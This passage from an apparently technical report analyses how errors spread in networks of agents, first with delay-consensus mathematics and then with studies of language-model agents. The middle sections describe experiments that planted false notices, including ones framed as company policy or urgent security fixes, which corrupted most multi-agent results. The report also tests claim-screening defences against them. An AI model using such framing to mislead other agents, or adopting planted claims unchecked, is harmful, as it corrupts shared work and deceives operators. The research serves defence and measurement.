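Without delay, agents in the complete graph vary much less than those in the ring, because nine others pull back any agent that drifts. At a delay of 0.15, the complete graph's variance is instead about two and a half times the ring's. Its agents exceed the tolerance nearly 400 times as often, because the tolerance is far out in the tail, where a modest difference in variance greatly changes the probability.

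The two networks have equal variance at a delay of about 0.139, which is 88% of the complete graph's stability limit. The dense network is therefore better over most of its stable range, but it deteriorates suddenly near the limit. An engineer who tested it at a delay of 0.10 would see no large gaps and have no warning of what happens at 0.15. The ring hardly changes between those two delays.

Somarakis and colleagues find a similar reversal between complete graphs of different sizes. Larger graphs are safer when the delay is short, but smaller ones are safer once the delay passes a transition point.

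### Total gain, not the number of links

Increasing connectivity does not always increase the risk of large fluctuations, as three changes to the example show. Somarakis and colleagues conclude in their abstract that it does, which is too general. The delay is 0.15 throughout.

| Network | Strength of each link | Variance per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 1.27 |
| Complete graph | 0.49 | 0.21 |
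| Complete graph | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Ring | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.34 |

Halving the strength of the links in the complete graph cuts its variance by more than 80%, to well below that of the ring. Doubling the strength of the ring's links also lowers the ring's variance, because most of its patterns were correcting too slowly. In the third row, each agent has the same total gain as an agent in the unit ring, spread over nine weak links instead of two strong ones, and the dense network again has the lower variance. The first network had high variance because each agent reacted to nine others at full strength.

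This agrees with the theorems of Somarakis and colleagues, who prove that no network can have less risk than one in which every pattern satisfies λτ ≈ 0.739. The network that reaches this minimum is a complete graph with links of strength 0.739/(nτ). They also prove a trade-off between risk and effective resistance, a measure that falls as a network becomes better connected. The product of the risk and the square root of the resistance has a lower bound that rises with the delay, so risk and resistance can't both be very small. Many networks are far above this bound, though, and in those an extra or stronger link can lower the risk.

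Pandey and Motee (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk Quantification in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, state the rule for strengthening all links by the same factor. If every pattern is still below the optimal rate of 0.739/τ after the change, all variances fall. If every pattern was already above it, they all rise. In between, some patterns calm down while others get worse, so the result depends on the network. (The paper states the second condition for the largest eigenvalue, but it has to hold for the smallest nonzero one.)

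A star shows even more clearly that the number of links is a poor guide to stability. A star of ten agents has nine links, one fewer than the ring, but its stability limit is 0.157, the same as for the complete graph with 45 links, because the hub reacts to nine others at once. Without delay, the hub has a lower variance than the other agents, 0.045 against 0.445, but at a delay of 0.15 its variance rises to 1.27 and theirs only to 0.53.

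Somarakis and colleagues write that the hub of a star is the riskiest agent at every delay. The covariance formula published by Motee and other co-authors in 2026 contradicts this, because it gives the hub a lower variance than the outer agents at delays below about 0.14. A designer deciding which agent to protect should calculate the variances for the actual delay.

### What one failure reveals about the others

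The gaps of different agents are correlated, so a large gap at one agent is evidence about the rest. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this into a measure of cascade risk. In the model, all the gaps together have a normal distribution with mean zero. If σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of two agents' gaps and ρ is their correlation, then seeing agent i at a gap of y changes the distribution for agent j to

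mean = ρ (σⱼ/σᵢ) y, variance = σⱼ² (1 − ρ²)

The mean moves towards or away from the failed agent, depending on the sign of ρ, and the variance shrinks a little because the observer has new information. Suppose agent 1 in the ten-agent example turns out to be 3 above the average, with a delay of 0.15. The values in the table are again calculated by putting the example into the formulas.

| Agent | Chance of a gap above 3, before | After agent 1's failure |
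|---|---|---|
| Ring, next to agent 1 | 0.002% | 0.15% |
| Ring, two places away | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Ring, opposite agent 1 | 0.002% | 0.41% |
| Complete graph, any other agent | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The cascade is much stronger in the ring in relative terms, with the neighbour's risk rising about seventyfold, but the neighbour is still safer than any agent in the complete graph. A network's cascade risk can look high simply because its agents almost never fail on their own, so comparing designs also requires the absolute probabilities.

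The agent opposite the failed one is at more risk than the failed agent's neighbour. In the ring's slowest pattern, one side is high while the other is low, so if one agent is far above the average, the opposite one is probably far below it. In this ring, risk falls with distance from the failure and then rises again. Pandey and Motee report something similar in their simulations, with higher risk both near the failed agent and far from it. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the risk in paths and rings as falling with distance.

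To score each agent, Liu and colleagues take the AV@R of its gap in the new distribution, for example the average gap in its worst 10% of cases. They compare it with the tolerance c and convert it to an index:

- The index is 0 if the AV@R is at most c/α, where α is a constant that sets how early the warning begins.
- It is infinite if the AV@R is c or more.
- In between, it is (α × AV@R − c)/(c − AV@R).

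An infinite index means that the average of the agent's worst cases reaches the tolerance, not that the agent is certain to fail. The value of a finite index depends heavily on α. With α = 1,000, an agent whose AV@R is half the tolerance scores 998, so the index is good for ranking agents but can't be read as a probability.

### As failures accumulate

If several agents have failed, the exact calculation requires inverting the covariance matrix of all the failed agents' gaps. Liu and colleagues avoid repeating this from scratch each time another agent fails. Let μⱼ, σⱼ² and σⱼₖ be the mean, variance and covariance given all failures so far. When agent k also fails, at a gap of yₖ, the new values for agent j are

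new mean = μⱼ + (σⱼₖ/σₖ²)(yₖ − μₖ)

new variance = σⱼ² − σⱼₖ²/σₖ²

The mean of the forecast for agent j changes only to the extent that agent k is not where the earlier failures suggested it would be. An earlier version of the paper, *Cascading Waves of Fluctuation in Time-delay Multi-agent Rendezvous* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), omits the square on σⱼₖ in the variance update, so the later version is the better one to implement.

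In the ten-agent ring, suppose that agent 1 is 3 above the average, and then agent 3 is too. The chance that agent 2, between them, has a gap above 3 rises from 0.002% before any failure to 0.15% after the first and 6% after the second. If the second failure is instead at agent 6, opposite agent 1, the effect depends on its direction. If agent 6 is 3 below the average, agent 2's risk rises to 1%. If agent 6 is 3 above, the two failures shift the forecast for agent 2 in opposite directions, and its risk falls to 0.0008%, less than before any failure. A monitor that only counted failures would treat these three cases alike, because each has two.

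In simulations of larger networks, with 20 agents, Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of risk can depend on where the failures are. Failures next to each other in a path or ring produce one broad region of high risk, while scattered failures produce several separate peaks. In a complete graph only the number of failures matters, and in a star only their number and whether the hub is among them. However, all the failed agents in these simulations have the same gap in the same direction, so the results don't cover cases where failures partly cancel. In the 2023 paper, the team also used the method to find the most vulnerable sequence of agents, by picking the agent at highest risk, assuming it fails, and repeating the calculation for the rest.

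Part of the effect comes from how the gaps are measured. Each gap is an agent's distance from the group's own average, so the gaps always add up to zero. If four of ten agents in a complete graph are 3 above the average, the other six must be 2 below it on average. That part of the cascade disappears when an agent's error is measured against an outside standard, such as the correct stock level.

A "failed" agent in this model has a large gap but still follows the same rule as before, and no other agent reacts to the failure as such. The formulas give what to expect elsewhere in the network given that gap, but they don't describe how a broken agent would affect its neighbours.

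With the settings that Liu and colleagues list for their simulations (b = 0.01 and τ = 0.05), an agent's gap has a standard deviation below 0.02 in every graph they tested. They place the failed agents at a gap of 4, which is more than 200 standard deviations out and would never result from noise. An agent that far off would almost certainly have broken in some way, so the correlations of a healthy network are a poor guide to its effects.

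If one agent is stuck at a wrong value, the others keep adjusting towards it until they are all near that value. Their gaps from the group average shrink, so a monitor of disagreement would show the network recovering while every agent became wrong.

### What a bound on the best network certifies

Delay and noise are often outside a designer's control, which leaves only the links to adjust. Somarakis and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore ask how good any network could be. For each agent,

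variance ≥ 1.53 b²τ (n − 1)/n

With ten agents, b = 1 and τ = 0.15, the variance floor is 0.207. If no agent may exceed a tolerance of 1 more than 1% of the time, the variance must be 0.151 or less, so no choice of links meets the requirement. Even in the best network, agents would exceed the tolerance 2.8% of the time. To meet the requirement, the designer has to reduce the delay to about 0.11. Liu and colleagues call the bounds feasibility certificates because they can show, as here, that no topology meets a requirement.

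The certificate works only in that direction. If a target is above the floor, some network might meet it, but the proposed one may still miss it badly. For example, the complete graph with unit links has the same floor of 0.207 but an actual variance of 1.27.

Liu and colleagues also give upper limits on the variance for any network that stays at least a small margin from instability. A safety argument needs an upper limit, but with the margin they assume, it is more than 400 times the lower limit. An engineer who knows the network's eigenvalues can compute the variance exactly, without either limit.

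For cascade risk after a single failure, the general floor is above zero when the two agents' gaps are positively correlated, but zero when they are negatively correlated, in which case it excludes no level of risk. The correlation is negative for every pair in a complete graph, for which Liu and colleagues derive a separate bound, and for half or more of the pairs in many sparse networks. In the ten-agent ring, for example, it is negative for all pairs three or more places apart.

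They checked the cascade bound on 10,000 randomly generated networks of 20 agents, with 3.8 million ordered pairs, and found no violation. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but weaker evidence that the bound is useful. With the listed settings, the floor on the AV@R for a positively correlated pair is about 0.005, far below the tolerance of 2 used in the test. Few designers would set a target low enough for this floor to rule it out.

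### When the parameters are uncertain

All these results assume that the delay, the noise and the link strengths are known, but an engineer would have to estimate them. Pandey and Motee (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, allow each parameter to differ from its estimate by up to a given percentage and look for the worst case in that range. Their earlier paper did this for the noise only. The general approach, distributionally robust analysis, finds the highest risk across a set of plausible probability distributions instead of relying on one.

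An error in the estimated delay matters more when the network is close to its stability limit. In the complete graph of ten agents, the estimated delay is 0.15 and the limit is 0.157. If the delay is 4% longer than estimated, each agent's variance rises from 1.27 to 8.3. If it is 5% longer, it reaches 0.1575, which is past the limit, and the fluctuations grow without bound. The same 5% increase would raise the ring's variance by about 1%. An error in the noise estimate has a much smaller effect on the complete graph. If the variance of the noise is 5% higher than expected, the share of time beyond a gap of 3 rises from 0.8% to 0.9%.

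Pandey and Motee's case study also uses an uncertainty of 5%, but its complete graph of 21 agents operates at about a third of its stability limit, where an error in the delay has a limited effect. Their results for particular networks shouldn't reassure anyone whose system operates closer to its limit.

Their measure is agent j's expected gap given that agent i has failed, in the worst case over the parameters, so it is an average rather than a tail measure.

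The worst case can also overstate the risk in one way and understate it in others. Pandey and Motee keep the problem solvable by letting the correlation between two agents take almost any value up to 1 when the delay or link strengths are uncertain. A 5% error in the delay would rarely change the correlation that much. This assumption also gives every agent in a ring the same risk, however far it is from the failure. The calculation can understate the risk because it varies one parameter at a time, which excludes a long delay combined with strong noise. When there is a delay, it also scales all links by the same factor, which excludes a single link that is much stronger than expected.

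Unlike the feasibility bounds, their upper bound on the worst-case risk could support a claim that a design is safe, provided the model and the assumed ranges hold. Their derivation also approximates part of the normal distribution's tail, so the actual worst-case risk could slightly exceed the calculated bound.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The plausible distributions in that analysis are all normal, which excludes the rare, large disturbances that matter most for tail risk. Suppose each agent in the ten-agent ring has no noise except a sudden jump of 5, up or down, once every 25 units of time on average. The noise then has the same variance as before (5²/25 = 1), and so does each agent's gap. But after each jump, the gap stays above the tolerance of 3 for about 0.3 units of time. Each agent therefore exceeds the tolerance roughly 1.2% of the time, about 600 times as often as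 with normal noise.

The reversal between dense and sparse networks also depends on the assumption that each agent's information about itself is late. If agents know their own current values and only their neighbours' values arrive late, then with a delay of 0.15 the variance is about 0.049 in the complete graph, nearly the same as without any delay, and 0.37 in the ring. The dense network still performs far better, and it remains stable however long the delay. Dense networks are dangerous in this model because an agent's many strong reactions all rely on an outdated value for the agent itself.

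Whether that applies to a purchasing agent depends on whether it remembers what it has ordered. An agent that counts its outstanding orders has up-to-date information about its own position, even though the deliveries are weeks away. For an agent that neglects outstanding orders, as the untrained language models in the Beer Game did, the pessimistic version of the model may be more realistic.

The remaining assumptions are harder to repair:

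- Linear responses: an agent in the model reacts twice as strongly to a gap twice as large. A real agent may ignore small gaps and panic at large ones, which would make a network calm in tests and violent after a shock. Fixed limits on its actions work the other way and stop fluctuations from growing forever.
- Equal delays: delays in a supply chain lengthen during shortages, and once they are unequal, the neat separation into patterns generally fails.
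- Symmetric links: the wholesaler responds to the retailer's orders much more directly than the retailer responds to the wholesaler's. A symmetric model can't reproduce the step-by-step amplification of the order-up-to chain.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Somarakis, Liu, Pandey and their co-authors tested their formulas on simulated networks that obey the same equations, which checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how language models behave. An agent that writes messages and places orders has no single number xᵢ that it smoothly adjusts, and it can make different kinds of mistakes from its neighbours.

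For tasks that do come down to a number, such as a price, a quantity or a delivery date, the central idea is easy to restate. What matters is the share of a gap that agents correct before they can see the effect of their last correction. Language-model agents act in turns, so a turn-based version fits them better. Suppose that in each round the agents remove a fraction g of a pattern of disagreement, as it stood d rounds earlier. The pattern dies out only if

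g < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

| Age of the information (rounds) | Largest stable correction per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 45% |

An agent that tries to close the whole gap in every round succeeds when its information is current. It oscillates forever if its information is one round old, and the oscillations grow if the information is two rounds old. The agent is the same in all three cases, and it would score the same in each on a test of single decisions.

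A tester can measure the delay from logs that record how old an agent's information is when it acts. To estimate the agent's gain, the tester can change one neighbour's reported value by a known amount, hold everything else fixed, and measure the average change in the agent's decision over many runs. Repeating this with larger changes would show whether the response is roughly proportional. Changing several neighbours' values at once would show whether the agent divides its response among them or responds to each at full strength. This last test is especially useful before anyone adds agents to a shared channel. If all the existing agents respond to each new one at full strength, the network's stability limit falls with every addition, and the network may already be close to the point where a slightly longer delay would make it unstable.

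## How errors pass between language-model agents

In the delay models, agents exchange numbers, and an error is a distance from the group's average. Language-model agents mostly exchange text. The number of agents that rely on a false sentence can grow even though the sentence itself does not, and researchers have used the mathematics of epidemics to describe this spread.

### From a wrong message to a shared premise

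Suppose four agents manage a shop's orders. A research agent wrongly reports that a supplier's delivery time has risen from two weeks to five. The software that connects the agents copies this report into the planning agent's prompt. The shop sells 20 cases a week and keeps enough stock for the delivery time plus one week, so the planning agent raises the stock target from 60 cases to 120. The ordering agent sees only the new target and buys 60 extra cases. A reviewing agent then confirms that the order matches the plan.

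Three agents have now relied on the false report, although only the planning agent read it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. The second condition catches hidden reliance, which a monitor would miss if it only searched the ordering agent's messages for "five weeks".

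The research agent could catch the error by checking its report against the source before sending it. The planning agent could look up the delivery time itself. The reviewing agent is least likely to catch the error, because the order matches the plan. Even if it does, the order may already be binding.

The kind of error also affects how it can be caught. If the planning agent misread a correct report, a reviewer with the same report could spot the mismatch. If the report itself is wrong, every later agent's work will be consistent with what it received, and only a check outside the conversation, such as asking the supplier, will help.

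### When an error keeps spreading

Xie and colleagues model the spread of one false claim. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim. In each round, an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Each neighbour that holds it persuades an agent that doesn't with probability β, the pass-on rate. The link matrix A has aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages, and 0 otherwise. Then

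sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The product is the probability that none of the neighbours succeeds. As long as few agents hold the claim, the model is nearly linear:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. After a few rounds, the expected number of agents holding the claim changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. The error therefore keeps growing when

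βρ(A) > δ

If every agent exchanges messages with d others, ρ(A) is d, so it is 9 in a complete graph of ten agents. In a star with one hub and nine leaves, it is 3. The value for the star can be checked by giving the hub a weight of 3 and each leaf a weight of 1. The weights of the hub's neighbours then add up to 9, and each leaf's only neighbour has a weight of 3, so both totals are three times the agent's own weight.

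| | Star with nine leaves | Complete graph of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 3 | 9 |
| Pass-on rate above which errors grow, if δ = 30% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Change per round, if β = 5% and δ = 30% | × 0.85 | × 1.15 |

With a pass-on rate of 5%, the same agents would eliminate a false claim in the star, but in the complete graph it would spread until about three of the ten agents held it at any one time.

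The star's weights also show that an error does most damage when it starts at the hub. In the linear model, a claim that starts there eventually has three times as many holders as one that starts at a leaf. After ten rounds with the values above, the expected number of holders is 0.39 if the claim starts at the hub and 0.13 if it starts at a leaf. In a complete graph, the expected number is the same for every starting point.

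These two networks had the same stability limit in the delay model, but here the star tolerates a pass-on rate three times as high, because a leaf's error can reach the other leaves only through the hub.

The criterion is misleading for a one-way chain because it describes claims that circulate, and a chain can do harm the first time a claim passes through it. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so the largest eigenvalue is zero and the formula gives no lasting growth at any pass-on rate. But in a single pass through five agents with a pass-on rate of 90%, the first agent's error still reaches the last agent 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

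### Planted errors in six frameworks

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and tracked its spread for five rounds, with 20 trials per network. The best-fitting pass-on rate was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a complete graph, and the correction rate was never above 0.025. With so little correction, the criterion predicts that errors will grow in almost any network that contains a loop. Because agents have no reason to object to a codeword, this test measures copying more than belief.

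In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in the sixth, LangChain. Adding a reviewer agent did not reliably stop the spread.

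In the two star-shaped frameworks, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Adoption after planting at the supervisor | After planting at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The gap is much larger than the linear model predicts. In a star with a supervisor at the hub and three workers, an error that starts at the supervisor should have only about 1.7 times the effect of one that starts at a worker, but the measured ratios are 10.3 and 6.3. A likely reason is that the model uses the same pass-on rate for every link, whereas workers follow a supervisor's instructions more readily than a supervisor accepts a worker's claims. A supervisor can therefore be good at containing its workers' errors and still pass its own errors to every worker.

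The wording of a false claim mattered as much as where it started. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages during data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. A bare claim rarely corrupted the final result, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, where it did so 46.7% of the time. The same kind of claim, presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, corrupted 77% to 100% of results in five of the frameworks. In CrewAI it succeeded in 32% to 52% of cases, compared with at least 98% in LangGraph, although both use star networks. A network's shape alone is therefore a poor guide to its pass-on rate.

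Correcting an error later leaves more contaminated work to repair. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Because this measure counts what had built up before the intervention, it would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly, so it doesn't show whether agents become harder to convince.

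### Screening claims between agents

Xie and colleagues then put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The filter has three modes for handling the remaining, uncertain claims. The fast mode forwards them with a warning label, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies them all.

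The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. The last column shows the number of tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) used per usable, uncorrupted result.

| Defence | Uncorrupted results | Usable and uncorrupted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
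| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard, which checks who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two methods often prevented corruption only because they produced no usable result. The filter's fast mode gave most of the benefit, while its strict mode added five percentage points but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

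Results were worse than average for some types of false claim. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept only 58% of results clean when the false claim looked like company policy, and even the strict mode kept only 77% clean when it looked like a security fix. An operator worried about rare disasters would care more about these cases than about the 94% average.

The filter barely helped when it labelled claims without blocking or returning them. Only 3.1% of results were uncorrupted, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version also used more tokens than the other partial versions in the comparison. The verification step relied on a knowledge base that the team built for it. In the shop example, the filter would need access to the supplier's true delivery time.

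These results also show that the growth criterion is a weak guide to how a real system behaves. With the filter on, the fitted value of βρ(A) − δ stayed above zero in both networks that Xie and colleagues analysed, so the criterion still predicted growth. But only 4% to 18% of agents held the claim at the end, compared with 76% to 80% without the filter, because the growth had become too slow to matter in a short task. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a guarantee for deployment.

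### Chains that remove errors

Passing work along can also improve it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made on their own. Agents answered questions on ten topics, such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and each later agent received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 to 1. A lower score means fewer hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements).

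In 250 runs with two agents, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345. In 250 runs with three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The set-up also lists chains of five and seven agents, but the reported results cover only two and three, so they don't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains.

Part of this improvement comes from the order of the models. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so a better last model would lower the score even if it ignored the earlier answers. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last and about 0.418 when it came first. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, but it may explain only a little over half of the drop from 0.422 to 0.272.

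The agents also removed some correct information. Across all handovers, they corrected 35% of the tracked claims and weakened another 19%, while 21% stayed wrong and 7% became worse. A further 11% of claims disappeared, and in about 4% of cases an agent damaged a correct claim. Factual accuracy over the three-agent chain fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, but the lower score would not be worth it if the agent left out a warning.

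These results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. A model can use what it learned in training to check a statement about photosynthesis, but not a claim that a company moved its data last week. Business agents depend heavily on such local facts, including stock levels, prices and delivery times, so the planted notice is probably the closer comparison for them.

### Dense links spread right answers too

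The spreading model tracks only false claims, so every extra link in it does harm. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how both wrong and right answers spread. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers forced one agent to give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's answer changed. For another 500 that the group had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer.

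Removing connections to turn a complete graph into a chain reduced the effect of one wrong agent by up to 19%. Adding connections to turn a chain into a complete graph increased the effect of one right agent by 10.5%. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density of connections.

The effect of density may be larger than these percentages suggest. The measure divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, which makes dense networks look less sensitive than they are. If all six agents were equally influential, a 19% fall in this measure would mean that one wrong agent changed the group's answer less than half as often in the chain as in the complete graph. By the same calculation, one right agent would change it about half as often in the chain.

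Dense links thus make a group more sensitive to any single agent, right or wrong. Whether this helps or harms the group depends partly on how accurate it already is. If a group answers 95% of questions correctly, a mistaken agent could spoil 19 answers for every one that a well-informed agent could correct. Unless lone dissenters are usually right, such a group has more to gain from containing errors than from spreading good ideas. Good ideas have much more room to help a group that is wrong half the time. Agents with authority to place orders should resemble the 95% group, because a firm would not otherwise give them that authority.

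Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask when a network can have enough links for good decisions but too few for errors to spread. Their growth condition is

R = qτρ(A) > 1

Here τ is the expected number of times an agent sends the claim along one link before someone corrects it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the claim. Checking facts in advance and rejecting a claim before repeating it lower q, while faster correction lowers τ. Halving either number halves R, so checks that prevent adoption and faster correction can substitute for each other.

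For good decisions, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If every answer has an independent 65% chance of being right, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90%. In a network of 32 agents with τ = 0.12, the possible designs in which every agent has the same number of neighbours are:

| Chance that a recipient adopts a false claim (q) | Neighbours that meet both requirements |
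|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | none |

When agents are too gullible, no number of links works, and the designer has to improve the agents or their checks.

The argument for linking agents densely depends on their errors being independent. If seventeen agents share a mistake, their vote is no better than one agent's answer, and linking them adds risk without improving the vote.

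The growth condition also assumes that adding a neighbour doesn't weaken the existing links. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication b among its neighbours, R = qb in every network, however dense. Similarly, in the delay model, the total strength of an agent's reactions mattered more than the number of its links. A group chat that puts every message in every agent's prompt behaves more as the growth condition assumes, unless long prompts make each message less influential.

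### Outbreaks on both sides of the threshold

Chance matters a lot in a small network. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a claim 21,000 times in networks of 32 agents, with 500 runs for each combination of settings. They counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim.

| q | Neighbours per agent | R | Share of runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
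| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

One run in 22 had an outbreak even when R was below the threshold of 1, so keeping R below 1 still leaves a substantial tail risk. At R = 1.2, four runs in five had no outbreak, which means a tester who saw several harmless runs couldn't conclude that R was below 1. Density also had some effect, even when each agent had a fixed communication budget. At R = 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of neighbours.

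The experiment with a real language model provides much weaker evidence. Six copies of grok-4.3 worked on 36 invented two-choice tasks in three networks. On average, a false claim misled 0.67 of the starting agent's two neighbours in a ring, 1.33 of four in a denser network and 1.67 of five in a complete graph.

Those numbers follow almost entirely from the instructions. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source, between 74% and 90%, and a stated reliability of 80% for the false report. The model followed the higher number in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents with sources below 80% accepted the claim. Each link misled a neighbour a third of the time on average, so the number of neighbours misled had to rise in proportion to the number of links. In the 12 tasks that the team followed to the end, giving each agent more than four neighbours didn't spread the claim further,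 because it had already reached every agent that could accept it. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tests whether the model follows a rule, so it doesn't measure how often agents believe one another's mistakes.

### The claim of a seventeenfold increase

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an error amplification factor as a multi-agent system's error rate divided by a single agent's. It defines a second factor for the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, apparently from the 2025 paper, but doesn't specify which of the two definitions applies.

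The figure of 17.2 can be a ratio of error rates only under narrow conditions. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the single agent would have to fail on less than 6% of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also proves that n agents with independent errors, each doing one part of a job, can raise the error rate at most n times, which is the series calculation from the start of this report. A factor of 17.2 would therefore require at least 18 agents or errors that aren't independent. The figure may well be a measure of extra work instead, and it isn't a sound basis for forecasting failure rates until it's clear which of the two it measures.

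The idea behind the comparison is sound, because a coordinator that catches a share d of its workers' errors lowers the limit from n to n(1 − d). But this calculation leaves out the coordinator's own errors, which reached every agent in the LangGraph and CrewAI experiments.

### Predicting a system from its agents

A developer would like to know how a workflow will handle errors without testing every possible combination of agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA. They run the same task with and without a planted error, and a separate language model scores how much the content of each agent's input and output changes. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. For each agent, they then estimate two matrices:

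change in input = A × (changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = M × (change in input)

Here A describes how earlier changes combine in one agent's prompt, and M describes how the agent responds. This A is not the link matrix of the spreading model. If one agent passes on 40% of a factual change and the next passes on half of what it receives, an initial change of 0.5 becomes 0.1. M is a gain in the sense used throughout this report, but it covers several kinds of error at once.

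Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's ranking of conditions from least to most sensitive had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit from the planted error to the final output. REPA predicted the size of the changes only slightly better than the direct fit, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can help developers choose between designs, but they can't use it to determine how large a failure will be.

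The same measurements can show where to intervene. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled part of an agent's role, which cut accuracy from 32% to 17%, and then let each repair method restore one agent. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to 31%. In another experiment, they gave extra evidence only to the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no extra evidence, using 16% more tokens. This approach used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give evidence to every agent. Compared with that alternative, accuracy was 4 points higher with the largest model, 2 points lower with Qwen3.5 9B and lower still with Qwen2.5 14B.

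To extend the tests, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten sets. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 on this benchmark but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so developers would have to check the method on their own task. They would also need about 100 measurements per agent for reasonably stable estimates. The scores depend on the judging model as well. In the team's audit, the main judge agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors but less well on hallucinations. The audit didn't cover the older scores used for the main predictions.

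Where an error entered affected accuracy more than the choice of workflow did. An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in an input shared by all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When the error is in a shared input, no agent has a correct version to compare it with.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

Almost all of these experiments measure averages. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, except for the natural errors in the study by Jamshidi and colleagues. The experiments therefore estimate how likely an error is to spread once it exists, but not how often agents produce such errors or how much harm the resulting failures cause.

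Suppose an agent produces a convincing false premise once in 1,000 runs. If the agent is the supervisor and the premise always spreads, the system fails once in 1,000 runs. If the agent is a worker and the premise spreads 10% of the time, the system fails once in 10,000 runs. The tail risk differs by a factor of ten, but average accuracy differs by less than 0.1 percentage points, a difference too small to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

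Planting errors lets a tester study how they spread without waiting for a rare mistake. To estimate the tail risk, the tester would still need each agent's natural error rate, and the planted errors would have to resemble natural ones. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, bare claims and official-looking ones produced different results, which shows how much the estimate can depend on the kind of error planted.

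The low accuracy of the tested systems is another limitation. The Qwen workflows in the repair experiment answered only 32% of questions correctly even when nothing was broken. A system that fails on two-thirds of its tasks may spread errors very differently from one that fails once in 1,000 runs, because its agents have fewer correct messages to help them notice a mistake.

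## Shared causes and shared environments

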